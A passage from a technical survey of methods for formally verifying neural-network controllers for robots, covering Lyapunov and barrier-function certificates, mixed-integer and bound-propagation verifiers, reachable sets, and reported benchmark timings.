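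In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) prove a similar result for plants that switch between linear laws, using convex Lyapunov functions with a fixed number of linear pieces. If their loop stops, it has found a valid function or shown that none with that number of pieces exists. The basic version may run forever, so they add a cutting-plane argument that makes it stop. They also prove that deciding whether such a function exists is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely.

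Neither guarantee applies to the method of Dai and colleagues, which changes the controller and V at the same time, so a counterexample no longer excludes a simple half-space. A genuine counterexample is still useful in any of these loops, but a spurious one can do harm.

The case for finding the *worst* counterexample is weaker. Removing small violations while leaving a large one achieves little, and the second loop needs the exact maximum in order to descend it. But finding the worst state means solving a MIP to optimality, whereas gradient search can often find some violation in a fraction of the time. Three of the 2021 authors later worked with Yang and colleagues, who found such searches sufficient to guide training and ran a rigorous verifier only at the end. So a training loop can do without exact verification in most rounds, as long as a rigorous verifier checks the final controller.

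### From the box to a region of attraction

When both maxima are zero, one more MIP finds ρ, the smallest value of V on the surface of the box. It needs one binary variable for each face, or twelve for the planar quadrotor. A discrete step can jump across the surface, so the sublevel set that ρ bounds need not be invariant.

Chen and colleagues had avoided the problem a year earlier. Their threshold is the smallest value of V in the plant model's domain outside the box, not just on its surface. They also require that no step from the box leaves that domain. If V at the present state is at or below the threshold, V at the next state is lower, so the next state cannot be outside the box, where V is at least as large as the threshold.

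Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a region found this way can be much smaller than the box. V is already fixed when the last MIP runs, and training does not reward a V with large sublevel sets. In simulation, their pendulum converged from many states outside its certified region, including some outside the verified box. They suggest searching for V and its sublevel set together in future work. They give no number for the size of either quadrotor's certified region.

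### How long training took

Dai and colleagues timed both loops on small boxes, using the commercial solver Gurobi on an Intel Xeon processor:

| Robot | Collecting counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 948.3 s | 1,004.7 s |
| 3D quadrotor | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The entries are averages over ten runs, except for the 3D quadrotor, which had only three. On the planar quadrotor, the two methods' averages are close only when failed runs are excluded. The average of 948.3 s leaves out two runs that had found nothing after six hours. If these were two of the ten, counting each as six hours would raise the average to about 5,080 s, five times that of the other method.

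Collecting counterexamples is probably faster on the pendulum because it takes many gradient steps after each call to the solver, while the other loop takes one. Dai and colleagues suspect that on larger problems it overfits, removing the violations at the stored states but creating new ones elsewhere. In a planar quadrotor run, its loss fluctuated wildly while the other loop's fell steadily. They call the comparison inconclusive, which seems reasonable given so few runs. Both loops also use the same exact solver, so without a relaxed verifier for comparison, the results cannot show whether exact counterexamples were worth the time.

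For larger boxes, they started from a small one and enlarged it in stages, each time continuing from the networks that had passed the previous stage. The pendulum took a few minutes for a box of 36 degrees to either side of upright, and three hours for a full turn with angular speeds up to 5 radians per second. The planar quadrotor took 20 minutes for a box that extends 10 cm from the hover point and one day for a large one. The large box has more than 100,000 times the volume of the small one but took only about 72 times as long. A grid of fixed spacing would not scale this way. The solver's work depends on how many linear pieces it examines, and a single piece can cover a large part of the box.

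These results date from 2021, and MIP-based methods have since improved. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, 2023) presents a mixed-integer verifier that uses the structure of the stability conditions. On a path-tracking task, the method ran ten times faster than recent alternatives and produced a region of attraction ten times larger. Wu claims it is the first automated method to return a provably stable controller on two other tasks, one of which involves a planar aircraft that takes off vertically. According to Yang and colleagues, the regions it certifies are also not guaranteed to be invariant.

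### What was proved and what was simulated

For the planar quadrotor, the solver proved the two conditions in a box with positions up to 0.75 m from the hover point, tilts up to 90 degrees, speeds up to 4 m/s in each direction and rotation up to 2.75 radians per second. The proof applies to the 14-neuron plant network. It covers every state in the box, but it guarantees convergence only from the sublevel set inside it.

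The comparison with the linear-quadratic regulator from 10,000 starting states is a simulation. It used the original equations of motion and not the plant network. The sampled box had about twice the volume of the verified one, so roughly half of the starting states lay outside the verified box. The simulation therefore tests much more than the proof covers, but with less certainty. It suggests that the controller works well beyond its certified region and that the plant network was accurate enough for this robot. (For the 3D quadrotor the plant network was less accurate, and V sometimes rose during simulated flights, although the craft still reached the goal.)

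In another experiment, Dai and colleagues fixed four of the six state variables and started 2,500 flights with horizontal and vertical speeds of up to 8 m/s. They then repeated this with other fixed values. All the flights in which the network failed started outside the verified box, which is consistent with the proof and stronger than what it guarantees.

The regulator failed because it commanded more thrust than the rotors could produce. With wider thrust limits, it would have stabilised many of the states it failed on. The network was trained with the limits built in as a clamp, so the comparison shows the benefit of accounting for them in a controller's design. A conventional controller that also accounted for them would have been a stronger baseline.

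The method also has limits that no solver can remove. It covers only robots that a continuous, reasonably smooth controller can stabilise, which excludes a unicycle, for example. As published, it works in discrete time, so it does not verify the robot's behaviour between steps.

### Checking a network against a trusted controller

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a conventional method that respects limits. At every step, the controller plans the best sequence of inputs over a fixed number of future steps, applies the first input and then plans again. With a suitable condition on the end of the plan, the closed loop is provably stable. However, a cheap chip may be too slow to plan thousands of times per second. Engineers therefore train a network to imitate the MPC controller, but the stability proof does not carry over to the network.

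Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, prove that a network is stable by comparing it with the MPC controller it approximates. Unlike Dai and colleagues, they do not search for a Lyapunov function. They consider alternating between a learner and a verifier computationally demanding and note that it may never converge. For a linear plant and a quadratic cost, the MPC controller is a piecewise-linear function of the state, so a mixed-integer program can represent both controllers exactly. For each limit in the planning problem, a binary variable records whether the optimal plan is at that limit. They encode networks with ReLU units, and the encoding extends to leaky ReLU units.

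The first of two proposed tests finds the largest difference between the network's output and that of a model predictive controller (MPC) over all the states considered. This version of MPC stays stable even if a disturbance of limited size is added to every input. If the network never differs from the MPC by more than that limit, the difference acts like a tolerated disturbance, so the network drives the state into a small set around the goal, where a linear controller takes over.

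Schwan and colleagues applied this test to a power converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The state consists of a current and a voltage, and the input is the fraction of time that a switch stays closed. They designed the robust controller to tolerate disturbances of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons to imitate it from 5,000 samples. The solver found that the network and the controller differ by at most 0.073, which proves stability throughout the region where the planning problem has a solution. Exactness was convenient here but not essential, since any verifier that could bound the difference by 0.1 would have proved the same.

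The second test applies to ordinary MPC, which has no built-in tolerance. It uses the cost of the optimal plan as the Lyapunov function and checks directly whether this cost falls at every step under the network. Because the cost is quadratic, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is usually harder to solve. For the converter, a simplified controller differed from the original by up to 0.24, almost a quarter of the input's range, but the second test still proved it stable. The controller also ran on an inexpensive chip, where it took at most 27.5 microseconds per step and kept current and voltage within their limits during start-up. Its certified region was small, unlike the robust controller's, because the calculation of the region relied on a crude bound on how quickly the controller's output can change.

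This second test can prove stability where a less direct one fails. An earlier method infers stability from two numbers, the largest difference between the controllers and the rate at which that difference can change from state to state. Schwan and colleagues compared the two methods on a simple system with a position and a velocity. To prove convergence to the goal, the earlier method needed a difference below 0.001, which none of their networks achieved. The direct test proved convergence for nearly all of them, including very small ones. The exceptions were networks with a single layer of 8 to 12 neurons, and Schwan and colleagues attributed these failures to chance in training. The earlier method failed because its condition was too strict, even though the solver computed the largest difference exactly.

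The alternative to a proof is a statistical test. Schwan and colleagues report that, for a problem of similar size, earlier researchers needed about 500 hours to establish by sampling that a learned controller was stable with 99% probability. Solving the MIP can also be slow, since the time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but the answer covers every state. Both of Schwan and colleagues' tests assume a linear plant and an MPC controller to compare with, so they could certify a quadrotor near its hover point but not one tilted by 90 degrees.

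## Exact proofs that a robot stays out of unsafe regions

A verified Lyapunov function V offers some protection against collisions, because the robot never leaves the sublevel set in which it starts and so cannot hit an obstacle outside that set. But V has to decrease at every step, which restricts the shape of its sublevel sets, and a set large enough to be useful may well contain the obstacle. The conditions on a barrier function are weaker because they concern only its sign. It must be negative at every unsafe state, and once it is zero or positive it must stay so.

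### The corners of a barrier

The exact methods for barrier functions treat time as continuous, so they also cover the robot's motion between control steps. Instead of the next state, the plant model gives ẋ, the rate at which each number in the state changes. If the barrier function b is smooth, the test is simply that at every state where b is zero, some permitted input keeps b from falling. This means the gradient of b times ẋ must be at least zero for that input.

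A ReLU or leaky ReLU network has no gradient where a neuron's input is exactly zero, because the linear pieces that meet there have different slopes. Such states take up no volume, and a random sample would almost certainly contain none of them. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show with a small example that a verifier cannot ignore them. The plant has two state variables and an unlimited input u:

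ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂.

The state must stay within a distance of 3 from the origin, and the candidate barrier is b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. The states where b is at least zero form a diamond inside the safe region, with its corners at a distance of 1 from the origin. On each of the diamond's four sides, some input keeps b from falling. On the upper right side, b changes at the rate −u − 5x₂, so any u up to −5x₂ works. On the upper left side, the rate is u + 2x₁ − 5x₂, so any u of at least 5x₂ − 2x₁ works. At the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the right side requires u ≤ −5 and the left side requires u ≥ 5, so no input satisfies both. There x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever the input is, and the state leaves the diamond. A verifier that checked the sides but not the corners would wrongly conclude that the state can always be kept inside the diamond.

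The exact condition of Zhang and colleagues handles corners too. At every state where b is zero, there must be a linear piece touching that state and a permitted input that together meet two requirements:

- The state moves into the piece or along its edge. Each neuron whose input is zero must therefore keep the sign it has in that piece, or stay at zero.
- The value of b does not fall along the piece.

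Inside a piece, no neuron's input is zero, so only the second requirement applies. At the top corner of the diamond, moving into the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, but keeping b from falling requires u ≤ −5. The requirements for the left-hand piece conflict in the same way, so the condition correctly rejects this barrier. Zhang and colleagues prove that a controller keeps the state in the set where b ≥ 0 if and only if it meets the condition everywhere on the boundary. A separate check shows that this set contains no unsafe state.

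Their algorithm has three steps:

1. It divides the state space into small boxes, bounds b on each with a relaxation, and keeps the boxes where b might be zero.
2. In these boxes, interval arithmetic lists the neurons that could change sign. Linear programs then discard the sign combinations that never occur on the boundary.
3. For each remaining piece, and for each set of pieces that meet on the boundary, an optimisation problem searches for a state at which no permitted input works.

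The relaxations in the first two steps only narrow the search, and the third step uses the exact function. The difficulty of the third step depends on the plant. If the plant is linear and the input is unlimited, the problem for each piece is a linear program. Otherwise, it is usually a nonlinear program.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a standard polynomial system called Darboux, on a drone that has to steer around a tree trunk, and on a spacecraft that must stay close to another. Some of the results were:

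| System | Numbers in the state | Neurons in the barrier network | Pieces on the boundary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 108 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 620 s |
| Drone | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 185 s |
| Drone | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 270 | 89 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h |

All of these barriers passed. The researchers deliberately stopped training two other networks early, and both failed because their supposedly safe sets overlapped the unsafe region. The general-purpose SMT solver dReal verified only the three smallest Darboux networks, the largest of which had 32 neurons, and returned no result for the others within three hours. For the drone's barrier with two layers of 64 neurons, the exact method took 3.3 hours. Checking the safety conditions took 18 seconds of that, and finding the pieces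 took the rest.

The proof establishes that a safe input exists at every boundary state, regardless of which controller the robot uses. A *safety filter* on the robot then has to choose a safe input. It takes the input a controller computes and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition, by solving one or more small quadratic programs at every moment. A leaky ReLU controller could be used with such a filter without being verified itself.

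When dReal checked one of the drone's barriers together with the controller used in training, it found a state close to the boundary where the controller made b fall at a rate of 1.30. With no steering, b would have risen slightly. Zhang and colleagues treat dReal's result as a false negative, which is right if the filter will run on the drone. The counterexample matters if the drone will fly with the original controller and no filter.

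### Fewer pieces and a faster search

Finding the pieces takes most of the verification time, so one approach is to train barriers that have fewer of them. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the number of neurons whose signs differ between pairs of states near the boundary. A sign jumps between values and has no useful derivative, so the penalty uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead. It compares only states in the same cluster, because opposite sides of the boundary may need quite different signs.

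On the spacecraft, a barrier with four layers of eight neurons had 6,371 pieces on its boundary without the penalty and 627 with the strongest penalty, and it covered the same share of the safe region. Without the penalty, barriers with two layers of 16 neurons had too many pieces to verify in time. In one of the drone networks, however, the penalty reduced the number of pieces from 40 to 13 but also shrank the certified set by about 6%.

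SEEV also replaces the grid of boxes, which takes too much computation as the number of state variables grows, with a search along the boundary. The search starts from a safe state and an unsafe one. Since b is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the line between them, which gives the first piece on the boundary. The algorithm then flips the sign of one neuron at a time and uses linear programs to test whether the resulting neighbour exists and also touches the boundary. It repeats this for every new piece until it finds no more. This covers one connected boundary, so if the safe or unsafe states form several separate regions, the search has to start again for each.

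Finally, the verifier tries easy tests before the exact one. If b rises on all the pieces that meet at a corner when the input is zero, for example, then zero is a safe input there and the corner needs no further work. In most of the benchmarks, such tests settled every corner. The times for the new verifier and the one from 2023 were:

| System | Numbers in the state | Neurons in the barrier network | 2023 verifier | SEEV |
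|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Drone | 3 | 128 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 299 s | 60.1 s |
| Eight-dimensional benchmark | 8 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | over 3 h | 22.4 s |

When verification fails, the counterexample goes back into the training set, as it does in the method of Dai and colleagues for Lyapunov functions.

### A condition for the leaky ReLU

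The exact condition is simpler if the controller is fixed in advance. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026), Ren, Xue and colleagues assume that the plant model already includes the controller, so ẋ is a continuous function of the state alone. They prove that the robot never leaves the set where b is at least zero if and only if, on every *valid* piece, b does not fall at any boundary state in that piece. A piece is valid if it contains a whole stretch of the boundary, rather than just touching it at a corner or an edge.

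Corners need no separate treatment because ẋ is continuous. If b fell at the end of one side of the diamond, it would also fall just before the end. A continuous controller has only one value of u at the top corner, which cannot be both at most −5 and at least 5, so the check fails on one of the two sides. If ten pieces meet at a point, this method checks at most ten pieces instead of up to 1,023 combinations. However, a proof now applies to only one controller, whereas the 2023 condition leaves the choice of input open and even allows a controller that switches abruptly at a corner.

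The condition holds for every continuous piecewise-linear function, including leaky ReLU networks. Ren and colleagues tested the method only on plain ReLU networks, so nobody has yet measured how it performs on leaky ones.

Ren and colleagues also criticise the earlier methods. Some treat the derivative of the ReLU as a step function, which isn't rigorously justified at a corner, and then bound the possible rates of change of b with a relaxation. The 2023 condition avoids this mistake, but it contains strict inequalities, which optimisation software cannot handle. An implementation has to use a stricter condition instead, which a valid barrier may fail. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that the 2023 method can prove barriers but not refute them. Its proofs also depend on the solver finding the best solution of every nonlinear problem, which solvers for such problems often don't do. This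 objection is the most serious, because a missed solution could be a missed counterexample. The theorem behind SEEV addresses it by requiring dReal for these problems.

For a linear plant, Ren and colleagues need only solve a linear program for each piece, which gives an exact answer. For a nonlinear plant, they first use an ordinary optimiser to search for a state where b falls. Any such state refutes the barrier, even if it isn't the worst one. If the optimiser finds none, they use dReal to try to prove that none exists. dReal may instead report that the condition fails up to a small numerical tolerance, which neither proves nor refutes the barrier. The condition is therefore exact for all plants, but checking it can be inconclusive when the plant is nonlinear.

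In the experiments this last outcome never occurred. The method settled all 24 cases, proving 17 barriers and refuting seven, while the 2023 method proved five and returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the others. The times still rose steeply:

| Plant | Numbers in the state | Neurons in the barrier network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 2 | 64, 64 | proved | 216 s |
| Nonlinear | 3 | 96, 96 | proved | 5.5 h |
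| Linear | 4 | 16, 16 | refuted | 525 s |
| Linear | 4 | 24, 24 | refuted | 6.3 h |
| Nonlinear | 6 | 8, 8 | proved | 348 s |
| Nonlinear | 6 | 12, 12 | refuted | 8.6 h |

The new method was faster in every case but one, where it took 205 seconds to refute a barrier and the older method took 198 seconds to return "unknown". Ren and colleagues compared their method's speed only with that of the 2023 method, so it is unclear whether it is also faster than SEEV. Refuting a barrier, like refuting a Lyapunov function, does not show that the controller itself is faulty.

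### Reachable sets

One can also prove safety without a barrier function, by computing where the robot can go. The *forward reachable set* after t steps is the set of states the robot can be in t steps after leaving a given set of starting states. The *backward reachable set* is the set of states from which the robot enters a given region after t steps. If that region is unsafe and no starting state is in the backward sets for t = 1 to 5, the robot stays out of it for those five steps. These methods use discrete time and a linear plant, x′ = Ax + Bu.

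A ReLU controller makes such sets awkward to describe because it treats each linear piece differently. The star-set method of Antal and colleagues keeps a separate star for every piece, whereas a *hybrid zonotope* describes the whole collection at once. Each point in a hybrid zonotope is a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors called generators. The multiples of the *continuous* generators can be anything from −1 to 1, those of the *binary* generators must be −1 or 1, and linear equations may relate the multiples to one another. Each setting of the binary multiples gives one convex set with flat faces, so n binary generators can describe up to 2ⁿ such sets.

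Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, write the graph of a ReLU in this form, and the leaky ReLU requires only a small change. For an input y between −1 and 1, let ξ₁ to ξ₄ be the continuous multiples and η the binary one. Then

y = ½(1 − ξ₁ − ξ₂ − η) and w = ½(1 − cξ₁ − ξ₂ − cη),

with ξ₁ + ξ₃ + η = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − η = 1.

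If η = 1, the second equation forces ξ₂ and ξ₄ to be 1, because neither can exceed 1. Then y = −½(1 + ξ₁) and w = cy, which is the negative piece. If η = −1, the first equation forces ξ₁ to be 1, and y and w both equal ½(1 − ξ₂), which is the positive piece. Setting c = 0 gives the formula for the plain ReLU.

The method finds the backward set by building the graph of the whole controller, a set of state-input pairs, and keeping the pairs that the plant maps into the target region. Each step adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations for every neuron, plus a few more that describe the region of states and link it to the target, so the description grows linearly with the number of steps. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu compute exact forward sets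 by cutting the set at each neuron and taking the union of the two halves. This requires far more binary generators, on the order of 2ⁿ in the worst case for a controller with n neurons, or about 33,000 for 15 neurons.

The first example of Zhang, Zhang and Xu is an object that moves along a line, with a position, a velocity and a limited acceleration. Its controller has 15 neurons, and clamping the output adds two more. After five steps, the backward set has 352 continuous generators, 85 binary generators and 265 equations. Computing the five sets took 0.05 seconds, and the MIPs that test whether they contain a starting state took another 0.64 seconds. The problem is still difficult despite the small description, because 85 binary generators could in principle stand for 2⁸⁵ pieces, which the MIP solver has to search through.

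Computing the exact sets proved that the object stays safe for five steps. Two relaxed methods took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds and raised false alarms, although the times are hard to compare because the programs were written in different languages. For a ground robot with four state variables and a controller of the same size, the exact computation also took less than a second.

Zhang and Xu measured how much larger relaxed forward sets were than exact ones. Over two steps of a similar example, their exact method took 0.15 seconds. A fast relaxation took 0.03 seconds, but the excess was 3.34 times the size of the exact set. Splitting the starting set reduced the excess to 0.23 times that size but raised the time to 2.3 seconds. The exact method was the better choice for this problem, which had two state variables and two steps.

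These computations are exact only because the plant is linear. Both papers suggest handling a nonlinear plant by enclosing it between piecewise-linear bounds, but the resulting sets are no longer exact. The proofs also cover only the time steps computed, whereas a barrier function protects the robot for as long as it operates.

### A robot guided by LiDAR

So far the controller has received the state directly. Many robots have to work from sensor readings instead, such as those from a *LiDAR*, which uses laser beams to measure the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, verify a robot whose ReLU controller receives LiDAR readings. They look for the starting positions from which the robot is certain to avoid every obstacle.

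The sensor can be included in an exact analysis because straight walls produce linear readings. If a beam points to the right and meets a wall at x₁ = 5, the reading is 5 − x₁. The reading stays linear until the robot moves far enough that the beam passes the end of the wall and hits something else, when it may jump. Sun and colleagues therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm that divides the workspace into regions where the readings are a linear function of position plus a constant. Within each region, the sensor acts like an extra linear layer in front of the network.

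A preliminary search then rules out as many combinations of active and inactive neurons as possible, and a solver lists those that can occur in each region. The method uses these combinations to build a finite model in which the robot moves from one region to another, and looks for starting regions that never lead to an obstacle. The method represents the sensor and network exactly, but the finite model treats all states in a region alike, so the method may reject a safe starting state.

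The method depends on the strong assumptions that the workspace is two-dimensional, the plant is linear, and every obstacle is a convex polygon whose position is known in advance. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for a robot with a LiDAR, since robots often carry one because their surroundings are not fully known. The proof would cover a robot in a mapped warehouse, but not one that encounters a pallet missing from the map.

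### Unlimited time from an existing safety proof

For some machines, control engineers have already worked out which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this knowledge to prove a network safe for unlimited time. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a *control envelope*, a rule specifying which actions are permitted in each state. A proof in a logic for programs that interact with physical processes shows that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever. The remaining step is to prove that the network always chooses a permitted action.

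The running example is a car that follows another one. The rule always permits full braking, but it permits a constant speed difference, or some other acceleration, only if certain conditions on the distance and the speed difference hold. The controller must decide at least once every T seconds, and the proof accounts for the motion in between. The verifier must then check that the network chooses a permitted acceleration in every state of the envelope's invariant set. This check concerns a single decision of the network. Only the proof of the envelope deals with the car's movement, so errors cannot accumulate from step to step as they do in relaxed reachable sets.

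The difficulty is that such queries are usually nonlinear. A car that closes in at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to lose its excess speed, but at 20 m/s it needs 40 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The efficient network verifiers handle only linear conditions. A second method, Mosaic, gets around this limit in three steps:

1. It encloses the nonlinear conditions in linear ones and splits the query into simple parts that an existing verifier can answer.
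2. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic extends it to the surrounding region in which the network is linear.
3. Within that region, a solver for polynomial conditions decides exactly whether the original condition fails.

Mosaic is therefore sound and complete even though it begins with a relaxation. It can also list all the regions in which the network breaks the rule, which helps engineers retrain the network or decide where a backup controller should take over.

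On a standard benchmark for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, Teuber and colleagues proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and listed the regions where the others fail. They report that competing tools, which follow the closed loop step by step, could not provide such guarantees because of their approximation errors. Mosaic's theory covers all piecewise-linear networks, including leaky ReLU ones, but the published program accepts only plain ReLU units.

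These results depend on the envelope, which requires a model of the machine and a rule already proved safe for it. This is realistic for two aircraft or two cars in a lane, but much less so for a legged robot on rough ground. The rule may also be stricter than safety requires. In that case, a network can break it without ever causing a collision, and a region on Mosaic's list shows only where the existing safety proof no longer applies.

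## The case for relaxation refined by splitting

Dai and colleagues could prove properties of their quadrotor only after replacing its equations of motion with a 14-neuron network, because mixed-integer programming needs piecewise-linear dynamics. Yang and colleagues count this requirement among the method's main drawbacks. They also object that general-purpose solvers make little use of a network's structure. Li and colleagues add that these solvers gain little from graphics processors (GPUs), which perform the same simple calculation on thousands of inputs at once.

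Supporters of relaxation instead compute a rough but valid bound over the whole box of states. If the bound is too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier cuts the box in two and computes a bound for each half. One bound gives much less information than an exact solution, but it takes about as long to compute as one gradient during training, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes together. The bounds also cover sines, products and most other operations in a robot's equations of motion, so the verifier doesn't have to replace those equations with a plant network. Supporters therefore expect to prove more about real robots with many rough bounds than with one exact solve.

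### Two lines for one neuron

A stable neuron needs no relaxation. For an unstable one with bounds l and u, the verifier encloses the leaky ReLU between two straight lines. The lower line is

w ≥ ay, for any slope a between c and 1.

It is valid because w is at least as large as both y and cy, and therefore at least as large as any weighted average of them. The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the graph, (l, cl) and (u, u). The graph bends only upwards, so it never rises above this chord:

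w ≤ sy + t, with s = (u − cl)/(u − l) and t = (1 − c)u|l|/(u − l).

The constant t is the same excess at y = 0 that a fractional β allows in a MIP solver's first linear program. The chord and all the permitted lower lines together enclose exactly the triangle that this linear program uses. Both approaches therefore start from the same relaxation of a neuron, but a single pass of the one that needs less computation uses only one of the lower lines.

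Other operations have their own linear bounds. For example, where a sine curve bends downwards, a chord bounds it from below and a tangent bounds it from above. A product of two quantities with known ranges has two linear lower bounds and two linear upper bounds.

### Backwards through the network

*Bound propagation* combines these lines into one bound on the output. The toy controller has y₁ = h + 2v, y₂ = h + v, T = −2w₁ + w₂ and c = 0.1, with h and v between −1 and 1. To find an upper bound on T, the calculation runs from the output back to the state:

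1. T increases with w₂ and decreases with w₁, so an upper bound on T needs the upper line for w₂ and the lower line for w₁.
2. Since y₂ lies between −2 and 2, the upper line is w₂ ≤ 0.55y₂ + 0.9. The lower line is w₁ ≥ ay₁. Hence T ≤ −2ay₁ + 0.55y₂ + 0.9.
3. Writing y₁ and y₂ in terms of the state gives T ≤ (0.55 − 2a)h + (0.55 − 4a)v + 0.9.
4. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, so T is at most |0.55 − 2a| + |0.55 − 4a| + 0.9.

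With a = 0.1 the bound is 1.4. The best slope is a = 0.1375, which lowers it to 1.175. The lower bound on T follows in the same way, with the upper line for w₁ and the lower line for w₂:

| Method | Lower bound on T | Upper bound on T |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −6.2 | 2.6 |
| Backward pass with a = c | −5.8 | 1.4 |
| Backward pass with the best a | −4 | 1.175 |
| Exact range | −4 | 0.5 |

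Unlike interval arithmetic, the backward pass collects all the terms in v before taking a maximum, so they partly cancel. With the best slopes, it gives the same bounds as the linear program but doesn't need a solver.

In a deeper network, steps 1 to 3 repeat for each layer. The same procedure gives the bounds l and u of an inner neuron by treating that neuron as the output. Li and colleagues describe the program α,β-CROWN, which implements all this. The α in its name refers to the slopes a, which the program can tune by gradient descent. The β refers to an optional method that splits on the signs of neurons.

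### Search, bound, split

Li and colleagues recommend three stages for a typical control query:

1. **Search.** Gradient descent from a large batch of starting states looks for a violation, and moves any state that leaves the box back into it. If it finds a violation, the property is false and the run ends.
2. **One bound pass.** The program bounds the property over the whole box. If the bound proves the property, the run ends. Otherwise the next stage reuses the neurons' bounds.
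3. **Splitting.** The program keeps a list of unproved boxes. It takes a batch from the list, bounds all of them in parallel, discards those it can prove and halves the others. It also repeats the search inside the smaller boxes, where a violation may be easier to find.

An empty list proves the property. If the time limit comes first, the answer is "unknown".

The MIP solver proved by branching on β₂ that T never exceeds 1. Over the whole box, the best bound from relaxation is 1.175, which is too high to prove this. Halving the box at h = 0 narrows the range of y₂ in each half, which tightens the chord. The best bound is then 0.95 for positive h and 0.6 for negative h, which proves the property although both neurons are still unstable in both halves. In other problems, smaller boxes also help by making more neurons stable.

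How many boxes the program needs depends heavily on which dimension it halves. The simplest rule halves the longest edge, but for a robot, which edge is longest depends on the units. The box that Yang and colleagues use for their planar quadrotor is 8 m/s wide in each speed and 1.5 m wide in height, so the rule would halve a speed before height, but it would halve height first if height were in centimetres. A better rule uses the linear bound that the backward pass has just produced. It multiplies the size of the bound's slope in each dimension by the box's width in that dimension, then halves the dimension with the largest product, which is the one along which the bound varies most. Changing the units does not affect this product.

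For the toy controller, the best bound has slope 0.275 in h and 0 in v, so the rule chooses h to halve. Halving v would have been slightly better, giving bounds of 0.6 and 0.8. Li and colleagues usually prefer the rule but concede that it does not always help.

Some versions of α,β-CROWN also add cutting planes, as MIP solvers do. The clearest remaining difference is that an exact MIP solver computes the bound at each node by solving a linear program, while bound propagation uses a few matrix multiplications.

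### A sublevel set inside a box

The verifier accepts only boxes, but a stability proof concerns the sublevel set where V is less than ρ, whose shape depends on V. Yang and colleagues therefore write their requirement as an implication over a surrounding box B: if V is below ρ, then V must fall and the next state must lie in B. "If P, then Q" means the same as "not P, or Q", which gives

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B], for every x in B.

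The verifier can discard a small box if V is at least ρ throughout it, or if the two conditions in brackets hold throughout it. For a planar quadrotor, staying in B means satisfying twelve inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each of the six numbers in the state. Adding the decrease of V gives thirteen "or" statements, each of which the verifier has to prove on the whole box.

This can certify a larger region than the older condition, which requires V to decrease throughout B, for two reasons. First, B may contain states from which no controller could save the craft, such as a fast climb close to the upper edge. The older condition fails if V does not decrease at those states, but the implication places no requirement on them if V is at least ρ there. Second, ρ may exceed the smallest value of V on the surface of B. The certified region can then run along the faces of the box, as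 in the example of the square and the circle, whereas under the older method it typically touches the surface at a single point.

To find the largest ρ, Yang and colleagues start from an estimate made during training, multiply or divide it by a fixed factor until the verification result changes, and then bisect. Every trial value needs a new verification run.

On Yang and colleagues' planar quadrotor, a gradient search kept finding violations of the older condition throughout training, so there was nothing to verify. The older condition can still be met for a quadrotor, since Dai and colleagues had satisfied it on almost the same box, with a rotation limit of 2.75 instead of 3 radians per second. They used a plant network and a neural-network V, whereas Yang and colleagues used the equations of motion and a quadratic V.

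The implication also doesn't depend on relaxation. The program of Dai and colleagues already represents V(x) as a linear expression in its variables, so restricting the search to V(x) ≤ ρ would take one more linear constraint. Yang and colleagues' statement that MIP solvers do not directly handle a region defined by V thus seems too strong for a piecewise-linear V. The larger regions therefore support the new formulation, and bound propagation only indirectly.

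### What replaced the mixed-integer program

Yang and colleagues replaced the MIP with gradient search in training and with α,β-CROWN in verification. One of the two queries of Dai and colleagues also disappears, because the new V is positive by construction. It is either a quadratic function or

V(x) = |N(x) − N(x\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x\*)‖₁,

where N is a network, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The absolute value keeps the network's contribution from being negative, so it can no longer cancel the norm.

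Training also does two things that the 2021 method did not. It rewards a V that is below ρ at a chosen set of states, which encourages a larger region of attraction. It penalises large weights, because a less steep function is easier to bound.

To compare verifiers, Yang and colleagues took networks trained with Wu's method and checked them both with α,β-CROWN and with Wu's mixed-integer verifier:

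| Task | α,β-CROWN | Wu's MIP verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart with a pole | 129 s | 448 s |
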